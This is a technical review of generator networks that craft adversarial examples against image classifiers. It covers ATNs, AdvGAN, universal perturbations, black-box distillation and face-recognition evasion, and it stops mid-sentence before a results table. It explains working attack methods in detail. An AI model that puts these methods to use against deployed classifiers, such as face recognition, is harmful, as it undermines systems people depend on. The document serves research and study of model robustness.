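# Generative models that produce adversarial examples: generators conditioned on the input and generators driven by noise

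## Adversarial examples and networks that generate them

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "gibbon". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps in sequence using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs labelled pictures through the network and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. The last layer gives one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest number becomes the label.

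An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong but a person would still recognise it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could change a network's answer with alterations too faint to see. Random noise of similar strength usually doesn't change the answer. The alteration has to shift many pixels in the right directions at once, so an attacker needs a way to search for it.

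For the first few years, researchers searched for an adversarial alteration to each picture separately. In 2017 several groups began training a second neural network, a generator, to output the alteration directly. Some generators take the picture under attack as input. Others take only random numbers and output either an alteration meant to work on nearly any picture or an entirely new adversarial picture.

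### How large an alteration may be

Write x for the original picture, f for the classifier and δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds. The adversarial example is then x + δ. Something has to keep δ small, since otherwise the attacker could paste a gibbon over the panda and call it an attack. That something is the perturbation budget ε, an upper limit on the size of δ, and "size" needs a definition. Two are common:

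$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}\qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. Take a picture of only three grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 255:

| Perturbation δ | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| (10, −10, 10) | 17.3 | 10 |
| (0, 0, 12) | 12 | 12 |

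An L∞ budget of 10 allows the first perturbation but not the second, while an L2 budget of 15 allows only the second. L∞ favours faint changes spread over the whole picture, and L2 lets the attacker make large changes in one corner.

For photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) limits the perturbation to an L∞ norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000. Each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm of an average picture. The two are not interchangeable, because changing all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 10 gives an L2 norm of about 3,880, nearly twice the L2 limit. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the L∞ limit of 10 out of 255 as a popular choice, but *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues,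 2026) runs its benchmark at 16 out of 255. Success rates measured under different limits are not comparable, because a larger limit makes the attack easier.

Neither norm accurately measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but use them because nearly all other researchers do.

### Attacks that start afresh for each image

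These attacks use the gradient of the loss function, which measures the classifier's error during training. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a neural network, is used in training to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It can also compute the effect of a small change in each pixel. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

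The cheapest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here y is the correct label and ∇ₓL is the list of pixel gradients. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the full ε. If the loss is approximately linear near x, this step increases the loss as much as an L∞ budget allows.

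The same paper gives a reason why such faint changes work. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m. Shifting each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The L∞ norm of the change is ε regardless of n, but the effect on the sum grows with n, so an attacker can change the sum far more with 150,528 values than with three.

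Neural networks are not straight lines, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which under L∞ moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. The "descent" in the name refers to descending the negative of the loss, which increases the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM and PGD as cruder and finer attempts to find the permitted δ that maximizes the loss. The loss has many separate peaks within the permitted region, so they also restart PGD from random points.

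A slower family of attacks instead fixes the wrong label t that the attacker wants and looks for the smallest perturbation δ that produces it. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way but found it too hard to solve exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label t. The weighting matters a good deal, and nobody knows the right value in advance. Carlini and Wagner, comparing ways to set up such a search, ran 20 rounds of binary search over the weighting with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps for one picture, though they note that far fewer would usually be enough.

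Each of these attacks produces a δ for only one image, however much computation it takes. Attacking another image requires a new search, which again needs the classifier's gradients.

### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether a single δ could serve for all pictures. A universal perturbation satisfies two conditions, one on size and one on reach:

$$\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_x\big(f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)\big)\ge 1-\tau$$

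where τ is the share of pictures on which the attacker will tolerate failure. Their algorithm begins with δ = 0 and goes through a set of pictures one at a time. If the current δ already changes the label of a picture, the algorithm moves on. If not, it computes the smallest extra push that carries this picture over the classifier's decision boundary, adds the push to δ, and projects the total back inside the budget. It repeats the whole pass until δ changes enough labels.

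Attacking a new picture then only requires adding δ to it, without computing a gradient. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the pictures into a different order, they got a visibly different δ that met the same two conditions. So a single classifier has multiple universal perturbations, and a generator fed with random numbers could in principle produce many of them.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, call algorithms of this kind "noise-based", meaning that they adjust the perturbation's own pixels. These algorithms are different from generators driven by random noise, so "directly optimised perturbation" is a clearer term for what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute.

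### Training a network to replace the search

A generator moves the gradient computation into training. An attacker trains a network G once against a classifier with frozen weights, after which G produces perturbations without any search. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, compare this to artistic style transfer. The first programs to repaint photographs in a given artist's style ran gradient descent on every photograph, while later ones trained a network offline to do the repainting in one forward pass.

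In symbols, the attacker stops looking for a δ and looks for the generator's weights θ. An image-conditioned generator solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f(\operatorname{clip}(x+s(G_\theta(x))))\big)\Big]$$

and a noise-driven generator solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ell\big(f(\operatorname{clip}(x+s(G_\theta(z))))\big)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over training pictures x or random vectors z. The function s scales the output down to the budget, and clip keeps pixel values within the valid range. The fooling loss ℓ is low when the classifier errs, and the simplest choice is the negative cross-entropy. Some systems replace the hard limit in s with a penalty for large changes. Generators that make whole pictures from noise also drop the "x +".

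The difference between the formulas has two consequences. First, G(x) can produce a different δ for each picture, while the δ from G(z) does not depend on the picture. A G(x) that returned the same δ for every picture would produce a universal perturbation, so given enough capacity, the best image-conditioned generator does at least as well on the training pictures as the best noise-driven one. Whether training finds that generator is an empirical question. Second, the noise-driven formula does not reward variety. The average over z cannot beat the result for the best single z, so a generator that returned that z's δ every time would do at least as well. Without a further term in the loss that rewards variety, the generator may not produce many different perturbations.

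One training step makes the machinery concrete. Take the three-pixel picture x = (120, 64, 250) and an L∞ budget of 10.

1. The image-conditioned generator takes x and outputs, say, (20, −10, 16).
2. The largest entry is 20, twice the budget, so scaling halves everything: δ = (10, −5, 8). Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, write this as multiplication by min(1, ε/‖G‖), where ‖G‖ is the norm of the raw output. An output already within the budget passes through unchanged.
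3. Adding δ gives (130, 59, 258). No pixel can be brighter than 255, so clipping returns (130, 59, 255).
4. The classifier turns the clipped picture into class probabilities, and the fooling loss turns those into one number.
5. Backpropagation carries the derivative of that number back through the classifier, the clipping and the scaling into G, and an optimiser adjusts G's weights.

Written out, with x̂ for the clipped picture, the last step is the chain rule:

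$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat x}\cdot\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial \delta}\cdot\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor is a gradient with respect to pixels, like the one whose sign FGSM takes. FGSM uses its gradient once and discards it, whereas here the gradient is used to update θ, so it also affects what the generator produces for other pictures. Derivatives pass through the classifier's weights, but the optimiser never changes them. The gradient through the clipped third pixel is zero, because moving its value slightly above or below 258 would not change the picture that reaches the classifier. Carlini and Wagner describe the same effect of clipping in their per-image search.

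Only the first step differs for a noise-driven generator. In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution and feed them to the generator, which outputs a perturbation δ without taking a picture as input. The scaling, adding, clipping and classifying steps stay the same. Because the generator cannot tailor δ to a picture, the combined gradients from many pictures train it to produce perturbations that work against most of them. A fixed-noise generator uses the same noise vector z throughout training, so it produces a single perturbation. This makes it an indirect way to compute what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute directly.

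After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier. An image-conditioned generator requires one forward pass for each new picture. A noise-driven generator requires one pass for each new perturbation, which the attacker can store and add to any number of pictures.

### What these systems take from generative adversarial networks

Much of this design comes from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce realistic pictures. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a picture. The discriminator D receives a picture, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. The two play for opposite ends of one quantity:

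$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between D and G, with one or more steps for D followed by one step for G. The paper compares G to counterfeiters and D to the police. In the ideal outcome, the fakes match the real data so well that D can do no better than output ½ for every input. D is useful in practice because its gradients are used to update G's weights, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains.

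Adversarial generators, like GANs, train G through a second network. In many of them, the two networks do not compete, because the second is the target classifier, which is already trained and stays fixed. Poursaeed and colleagues therefore use a fooling loss in place of the discriminator's loss. Other systems add a discriminator as a third network to make the altered images more realistic. The literature often calls all of these systems GANs. The noise-driven designs also share a problem that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues warned about in GANs, which is that G may map many values of z to the same output.

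Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that "adversarial training" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In work on GANs it means training G and D against each other, while in work on adversarial examples it means a defence in which the classifier's owner adds adversarial examples to the training set.

### Measuring success, and what the attacker must have

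The fooling rate is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation, regardless of the correct label. Other papers report the share of altered pictures that the classifier gets wrong, under names such as error rate or attack success rate. The two measures can differ noticeably. For example, VGG-19, one of the classifiers that Hayes and Danezis attack, correctly labels about 71% of their unaltered ImageNet pictures, so a perturbation of zero would give a fooling rate of 0% and an error rate of about 29%. Starting only from pictures that the classifier labels correctly removes most of the discrepancy.

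Both measures suit an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label t, and its success rate is the share of pictures that the classifier labels t after the attack. Weng and colleagues leave out pictures that already belong to class t, since those would count as successes even without an attack. The choice of t also matters, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish a random target from the easiest and hardest ones.

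Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights, and so its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has at most its outputs, either scores or only labels, and sometimes nothing. Generators fall between the two because the training step above needs the classifier's gradients, but using the finished generator does not. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, call this "semi-whitebox", which is fair as long as one remembers that the attacker had full access during training.

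An attacker without access to the target classifier can train the generator on a different classifier, called a surrogate, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a classifier that wasn't used to create it. Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in their first experiments, where a perturbation computed for one network also caused errors in others trained on different data. Transfer is distinct from universality, which means that the same perturbation works on many images. An attack can have either property without the other.

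## Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer, both at Google, called their generator an Adversarial Transformation Network (ATN). All their experiments are targeted, and they trained a separate ATN for each wrong label they wanted the target classifier to give. The ATN for the digit 7, for example, takes a picture of any other digit and returns a version that the classifier should label 7. They published a conference version of the work as *Learning to Attack* (2018).

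The classifiers they attacked are long out of date, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still in use. Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used it in *AuraMask* to build photo filters that hinder face recognition.

### The loss and the reranking function

An ATN's weights θ solve

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_x\ \beta\,L_X\big(g_\theta(x),\,x\big)+L_Y\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\,f(x)\big)$$

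where g(x) is the altered picture and f returns the classifier's list of class probabilities. L_X is the L2 distance between the altered picture and the original. L_Y is the fooling loss, without which the best ATN would simply copy its input. The number β sets how much closeness counts against fooling. It is a price, not a perturbation budget, so a trained ATN can still make a large change to a particular picture. Poursaeed and colleagues criticise the design on this point, because without a fixed bound the changes may be noticeable.

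L_Y is also an L2 distance, this time between the classifier's output on the altered picture and a list of desired probabilities. The obvious list has a 1 for the target class t and a 0 for every other class. Baluja and Fischer instead start from y = f(x), the classifier's output on the original picture, and change one entry:

$$r_\alpha(y,t)=\operatorname{norm}(y'),\qquad y'_k=\begin{cases}\alpha\cdot\max_j y_j & \text{if } k=t\\ y_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

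The reranking function r raises the target class's value to α times the previous maximum, with α set to 1.5, and "norm" rescales the list to sum to one.

In their example, the classifier ranks the labels for a picture of a 3 in the order 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 7, 6, 2, and the attacker wants a 7. The probabilities here are invented to fit that order:

| Digit | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
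|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the original | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 7 raised to 1.5 × 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| Divided by the sum, 1.885 | 0.318 | 0.080 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.477 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The desired order is now 7, 3, 8, 5, 0, 4, 1, 9, 6, 2. The 7 moves from eighth place to first, and the other nine digits keep their order. Baluja and Fischer reason that an image that still looks mostly like a 3 to the classifier needs less alteration than one that looks only like a 7. The procedure also needs no correct labels, since the desired order comes from the classifier's own output.

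With α = 1.5, the desired probability of the target class never exceeds 60%. The target class gets 1.5 times the probability of the class originally ranked first, so if the two share all the probability, they split it 60 to 40. An ATN that minimises this loss perfectly therefore makes the classifier rank the target class first by a modest margin.

### Perturbing a picture or redrawing it

Baluja and Fischer built ATNs in two forms. A perturbation ATN computes

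$$g(x)=\tanh\big(x+G(x)\big)$$

where G is the trainable part and tanh, a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, keeps the pixels valid. The original picture goes straight into the sum, so G only has to supply the change. If G's weights start out small, so does the change.

The second form, called adversarial autoencoding, has no such shortcut, so the network has to reconstruct the entire image from what its layers retain. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, usually after compressing it. In the adversarial version, the fooling loss also pushes the reconstruction towards the wrong label.

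### Results on handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Baluja and Fischer trained five small classifiers with accuracies between 98.5% and 99.1%, and targeted one of them, the primary classifier. All the ATNs in these experiments used the redrawing form. Some consisted of fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. Others began with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and ended with either a fully connected layer or deconvolutional layers, which enlarge a compressed image back to full size.

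The success rates are averages over ten ATNs, one per target digit, and leave out pictures that the classifier already gave the target label:

| ATN architecture | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| Convolutional, then deconvolutional | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Reducing β raised the success rate by 25 to 27 points for every architecture but made the digits less faithful to the originals. At the strictest setting, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the ATN could turn into a 1. When an attack succeeded, the reranking usually worked as intended, with the original label in second place between 92% and 98% of the time. Most altered digits kept their shape and their empty background, and the typical change was a darker patch in a light stroke. Xiao and colleagues later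 reached 86.2% on MNIST with a similar loss and a fixed L∞ limit.

The ten ATNs also differed in which pictures they could alter. Baluja and Fischer passed 1,000 digits through each network separately, and 283 of them received the intended label every time. If each attack had an independent 82.5% chance of success, all nine attempts to produce a wrong label would succeed for only about 177 pictures, so some pictures must have been easier to attack than others. Feeding each network's output into the next raised the number of pictures that received every intended label to 741, because each pass erased more of the original digit. By the ninth pass, most pictures were badly degraded and usually unrecognisable.

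Baluja and Fischer also tried giving the ATN the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer on the unaltered picture. Success rates hardly changed for two architectures, while the mixed convolutional and fully connected one gained 6.3 points at β = 0.010 but only 1.2 at β = 0.005. The extra input more consistently helped keep the original label in second place. For the deconvolutional ATN at β = 0.010, the share of successful attacks that did so rose from 95.5% to 97.6%. These gains are small given that such an ATN needs the classifier's hidden-layer activations for every new picture.

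### Transfer to other classifiers

The altered digits mostly failed against the four classifiers that had played no part in training. Baluja and Fischer then trained a new ATN against three classifiers at once, which in the table have an asterisk beside their results:

| Classifier tested | Trained on primary only, β = 0.005 | Trained on three, β = 0.005 | Trained on three, β = 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
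| Primary | 82.5%* | 93.6%* | 89.9%* |
| Alternate 0 | 15.7% | 34.7% | 37.9% |
| Alternate 1 | 16.1% | 88.1%* | 83.9%* |
| Alternate 2 | 7.7% | 82.7%* | 78.7%* |
| Alternate 3 | 28.9% | 64.1% | 70.2% |

Alternate 0 has the same layers as the primary classifier and differs only in its random starting weights, yet the first ATN fooled it just 15.7% of the time. The ATN evidently exploited details of the primary classifier's trained weights. The reranking function's narrow winning margin may have reduced transfer further, since a small lead on one classifier can easily disappear on another, but Baluja and Fischer report no transfer results for other values of α.

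Training on three classifiers roughly doubled success on the two unseen ones. The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. The 82.5% in the first column matches the deconvolutional ATN, although the paper's caption lists the mixed architecture used for the other two columns. Also, if Baluja and Fischer summed the three fooling losses, closeness to the original had only a third of its earlier relative weight. A looser penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because with three classifiers the stricter β gave slightly better transfer to the unseen ones.

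### Results on ImageNet

For photographs, the target was Inception ResNet v2, then among the best ImageNet classifiers, with an error rate of 19.9%. Baluja and Fischer tried three architectures for redrawing and two for perturbation, and trained each of the five combinations for four target classes, which made 20 ATNs. They measured success on 1,000 validation pictures:

| Form and architecture | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
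|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, Base-Deconv | 66.0% | 56.5% | 0.2% | 43.2% |
| Perturbation, Conv-FC | 79.9% | 78.8% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Redrawing, Base-Deconv | 83.0% | 92.1% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Redrawing, Resize-Conv | 69.8% | 61.4% | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| Redrawing, Conv-Deconv | 56.6% | 75.0% | 87.3% | 79.1% |

Base-Deconv reuses the first layers of the target classifier and adds deconvolutional layers. Conv-FC ends in two very large fully connected layers and has 233.7 million weights, compared with 3.4 million for Base-Deconv. Resize-Conv enlarges the image by interpolation, which avoids the checkerboard patterns that deconvolutional layers tend to leave.

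Baluja and Fischer conclude that redrawing is the better approach. On average it succeeded 79% of the time and perturbation 51%, but much of that gap comes from the volcano class, where both perturbation ATNs failed completely. Without volcano, the averages are 76% and 68%. Volcano was also the only class they used to choose the learning rate, α and β, and all 20 networks shared those settings. Because they trained each network only once, it is hard to tell whether perturbation ATNs have trouble with volcanoes or the settings favored redrawing.

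The two versions of Base-Deconv give a cleaner comparison because they have the same layers. The version that redraws the whole picture scored higher for every target class, by 17 to 88 points. But the table doesn't show how much each version changed the picture, and the one that redraws it may be changing far more.

### A generator that barely used its input

The most interesting result, which success rates don't show, is that both perturbation architectures produced nearly the same perturbation for every picture. The Conv-FC network for soccer balls, for instance, put a ghostly piece of a soccer ball in the lower left corner of each photograph. Baluja and Fischer write that these networks "learn to mostly ignore the input". They compare the patterns to DeepDream, a technique that alters a picture to strengthen what a network detects in it, often until recognisable objects appear.

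The redrawing networks behaved very differently. One that targeted "zebra" darkened the lines on the tarmac in a photograph of a space shuttle until they looked faintly like stripes. Another, targeting "volcano", speckled a dog's face with orange dots and left the background alone. The changes were probably tailored to each picture partly because the networks lost fine detail when they compressed it. They could not redraw sharp edges accurately, so L_X would have been high there even without adversarial changes. Baluja and Fischer suggest that this made edges and textured areas a convenient place for such changes, and many of the networks left a plain sky almost untouched while altering the outline of the dog's face.

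A trained ATN has no random input, so it returns only one altered version of each picture. The variety in the altered pictures came from using different input pictures, target classes and architectures. Baluja and Fischer hoped to use this variety in adversarial training by regularly adding new ATNs as a classifier learned, but they left the experiment to future work.

Baluja and Fischer give two explanations for why the perturbation networks settled on a fixed pattern, one based on the loss and the other on the architecture. The reranking function rewards an ATN for preserving the order of the other classes. A mark in a corner or along an edge probably covers less of the main object, so it can add evidence for "soccer ball" without disturbing the rest of the ranking. The architectural explanation is that the last layer of Conv-FC has separate weights for every pixel and colour channel, which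 makes it easy to draw a particular shape in a particular place.

The architectural explanation can't cover both cases, because Base-Deconv also produced a nearly constant perturbation and has no fully connected layer. When the same layers had to redraw the picture, their output depended heavily on the input. A more general explanation is that a redrawing network must use its input to reproduce the picture, or L_X would be very large. In the perturbation form, the original picture is added directly to the output, so G can keep the result close to the original without using x. One pattern is then enough if it fools the classifier on most pictures, as a universal perturbation does.

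Baluja and Fischer's evidence for the fixed pattern is a few example images. They don't measure how similar the perturbations were or test one image's perturbation on other images. They do report that different networks trained for the same target class produced substantially different patterns. *NAG* (2017), a paper on generating universal perturbations, describes the ATN as a generator of image-specific ones. The ATN does take an image as input, but the output of its perturbation form depended much less on that image than this description suggests.

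Later work found related behaviour under fixed perturbation budgets. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained an image-conditioned generator against one classifier and ran it on 1,000 pictures. They then stretched the perturbations to the full brightness range and showed them, without the pictures, to other classifiers. Three of these gave the target class average probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.35, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from a per-image gradient attack. The generator's perturbations therefore contained evidence for the target class on their own, although they could still have varied from picture to picture. Poursaeed and colleagues' untargeted image-conditioned generator converged to simple patterns that changed the label of most pictures but still contained features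 of the input picture.

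## AdvGAN and the use of a discriminator

An ATN's L2 penalty does not measure whether the altered image still looks natural. Xiao and colleagues added a GAN-style discriminator D to do this. Their system, AdvGAN, trains D together with an image-conditioned generator G against a target classifier f with fixed weights. As in an ATN, each generator is trained for one target class.

### The three losses

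The generator reads a picture x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The altered picture x + G(x) then goes to both f and D, and G's training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha L_{\text{GAN}}+\beta L_{\text{hinge}}$$

where α and β are fixed weights and

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(\max_{i\neq t}f_i(x+G(x))-f_t(x+G(x)),\,0\big)$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}}=\mathbb{E}_x\log D(x)+\mathbb{E}_x\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)$$

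$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\|G(x)\|_2-c\big)$$

The fooling loss L_adv, taken from Carlini and Wagner, measures how far the target class t scores below the highest-scoring other class. It falls to zero once t scores highest. As in an ATN, this term keeps G from returning the image unchanged.

The hinge loss is zero while the perturbation's L2 norm is below c and grows in proportion to the excess above c. The discriminator D can't limit the perturbation's size, because it receives only one image at a time, not the altered image paired with its original. Without the hinge loss, the generator G could replace a handwritten 3 with a quite different 3 that f misclassifies.

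The GAN loss penalises changes that stay within the norm bound but look unlike anything in real data, such as stray marks on the background of a digit. Xiao and colleagues draw D's real examples from the same class as the original image. If D were also trained on real 7s, G could lower its loss by turning a 3 into a convincing 7.

Here is one round of training on a picture of a 3 with target class 7, using invented numbers, with c = 3 and α = β = 1:

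1. G reads the picture and outputs a perturbation with an L2 norm of 3.5.
2. An optimiser adjusts D to give the original a higher probability of being real and the altered picture a lower one. D now gives the altered picture 0.2.
3. The classifier scores the altered picture 6.0 for "3" and 4.5 for "7", so the fooling loss is 1.5.
4. The hinge adds 0.5. The part of the GAN loss that depends on G is ln(1 − 0.2), or −0.22, which brings the total to 1.78.
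5. Backpropagation carries the derivatives through f and D into G, and the optimiser adjusts only G's weights.

Once the score for "7" exceeds the score for "3", the fooling loss for this picture is zero, and the picture affects G only through the other two terms, which favour a smaller or more natural change. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms in the GAN loss with squared errors, a common variant that makes training more stable.

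### Does the discriminator help?

Xiao and colleagues tested simpler losses on MNIST, with the same L∞ limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

| Loss | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| Fooling loss and plain L2 norm | 86.2% |
| Fooling loss and hinge | 91.1% |
| Fooling loss, hinge and discriminator | 98.3% |

The gain from the hinge makes sense, since a plain norm penalises changes well within the limit. The gain from the discriminator is harder to explain, because the GAN loss does not reward making f misclassify. The same generators are available without D, so removing D cannot worsen the best achievable sum of the other two losses. The extra 7.2 points must come from how training proceeds, better performance on new images, or how the losses interact with the L∞ limit.

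The hinge limits the L2 norm, so G can still make large changes to a few pixels, and an L∞ limit of 0.3 would then remove most of that change. D may discourage such isolated bright pixels and so steer G towards perturbations that survive the limit. Xiao and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also report only one success rate per loss, so some of the gap could come from settings that happened to suit the full loss.

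Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminative loss to their fooling loss but dropped it because it "led to sub-optimal results". They report no numbers for this experiment and don't say whether the fooling rate or the appearance of the images got worse.

The two findings come from different settings. Poursaeed and colleagues' remark is about universal perturbations from a fixed-noise generator. Such a generator cannot fit δ to the strokes or edges of each picture, so about the only way to make δ harder for D to detect is to weaken it. They also scale every output down to the budget, which removes one reason for an extra loss. Their L∞ budget on ImageNet is 10 out of 255, whereas AdvGAN's budget of 0.3 on MNIST is about 77 out of 255, enough to turn a black background visibly grey, so AdvGAN's discriminator had much more to correct. All of AdvGAN's reported attacks are targeted, while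 Poursaeed and colleagues ran both targeted and untargeted attacks and do not specify which kind their remark concerns.

A more direct test came from Merrigan and Smeaton (2021), in *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition*. They trained an AdvGAN variant to alter photographs of faces so that a recognition network would confuse them with a chosen person, the actor Nicolas Cage. Then they retrained it without the discriminator:

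| | With discriminator | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the recogniser used in training | 98% | 98% |
| Success against a different recogniser | 99% | 97% |
| Success against the first recogniser after blurring | 87% | 59% |
| Training time per pass through the data | 20 min | 15 min |

Merrigan and Smeaton conclude that the discriminator is an unnecessary burden when the aim is imperceptible noise. Training was steadier without it and tolerated a learning rate ten times higher. But their table shows a 28-point drop after blurring, which makes "unnecessary" hard to accept if the images are likely to be resized or compressed. Removing the discriminator also quickly spoiled the faces when they allowed larger pixel changes.

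Their other argument is that the discriminator could not have helped train the generator, because it gave every picture, altered or not, a probability of about 0.5. This doesn't follow, because a discriminator also outputs 0.5 at the ideal end point of GAN training, not only when it has learned nothing.

*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives more general reasons not to use a discriminator. A discriminator may be redundant if the perturbation is small enough, and fooling it doesn't guarantee that people can't tell the adversarial image from the original. Training the two networks against each other also makes convergence difficult.

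Discriminators have been more clearly useful where a small numerical limit on changes cannot keep examples valid. Text is an obvious case, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020), adding discriminators lowered the success rate on a set of film reviews slightly, from 94.1% to 90.2%, but raised the share of valid texts from 15% to 75%. Without them, the generator could most easily make a classifier call a positive review negative by inserting words such as "bad", which made the review actually negative.

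*SpoC* (2019) attacks by making synthetic images pass as real. Its generator alters them so that a classifier attributes them to a particular camera model. Without the discriminator, success stayed below 15% against three of four classifiers and reached 48% against the other. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for a related problem, generating the hidden triggers that attackers plant in training data. The method lost its effectiveness when an L∞ limit replaced the discriminator. The generator then seemed to exploit a helper network used in training instead of learning a trigger that worked on the victim.

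The discriminator's value depends a lot on the perturbation budget and the task. AdvGAN's MNIST result is weak evidence that a discriminator raises success rates on photographs under a tight perturbation limit.

### Whether people notice

The discriminator was meant to make the altered images look realistic, and Xiao and colleagues tested this with human judges. They altered 100 photographs, each 299 by 299 pixels, to make Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, assign each one a randomly chosen wrong class. Every attack succeeded. Fifty online workers then made 500 choices between an original and its altered version. They saw each pair for two seconds, then had unlimited time to pick the more realistic image. They picked the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

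The L∞ limit in this study was only 0.01, or about 2.6 out of 255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. At that limit, people would probably also have had trouble spotting perturbations from a generator trained without a discriminator, or from a per-image attack. The study included neither, so it shows that AdvGAN's perturbations were hard to see at this limit, but not that the discriminator was the reason.

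### Training against a classifier that only answers queries

To attack a black-box classifier b, Xiao and colleagues train a surrogate f to imitate its outputs, a process called distillation. In static distillation, the attacker collects b's outputs on images outside b's training set, trains f to match them, and then trains AdvGAN against the trained f.

The weakness is that f has learned to agree with b only on ordinary pictures. G is then trained to find altered pictures on which f errs, and many of these errors are peculiar to f. Dynamic distillation corrects them during training by alternating two steps:

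1. Hold the surrogate fixed and update G and D against it with the three losses.
2. Hold G fixed, query b on both the original pictures and G's latest altered ones, and update the surrogate to match b's outputs on both.

In symbols, the second step minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(f(x),b(x))+H(f(x+G(x)),b(x+G(x)))\big]$$

where H is the cross-entropy between the two classifiers' outputs. Static distillation uses only the first term. The results were very different:

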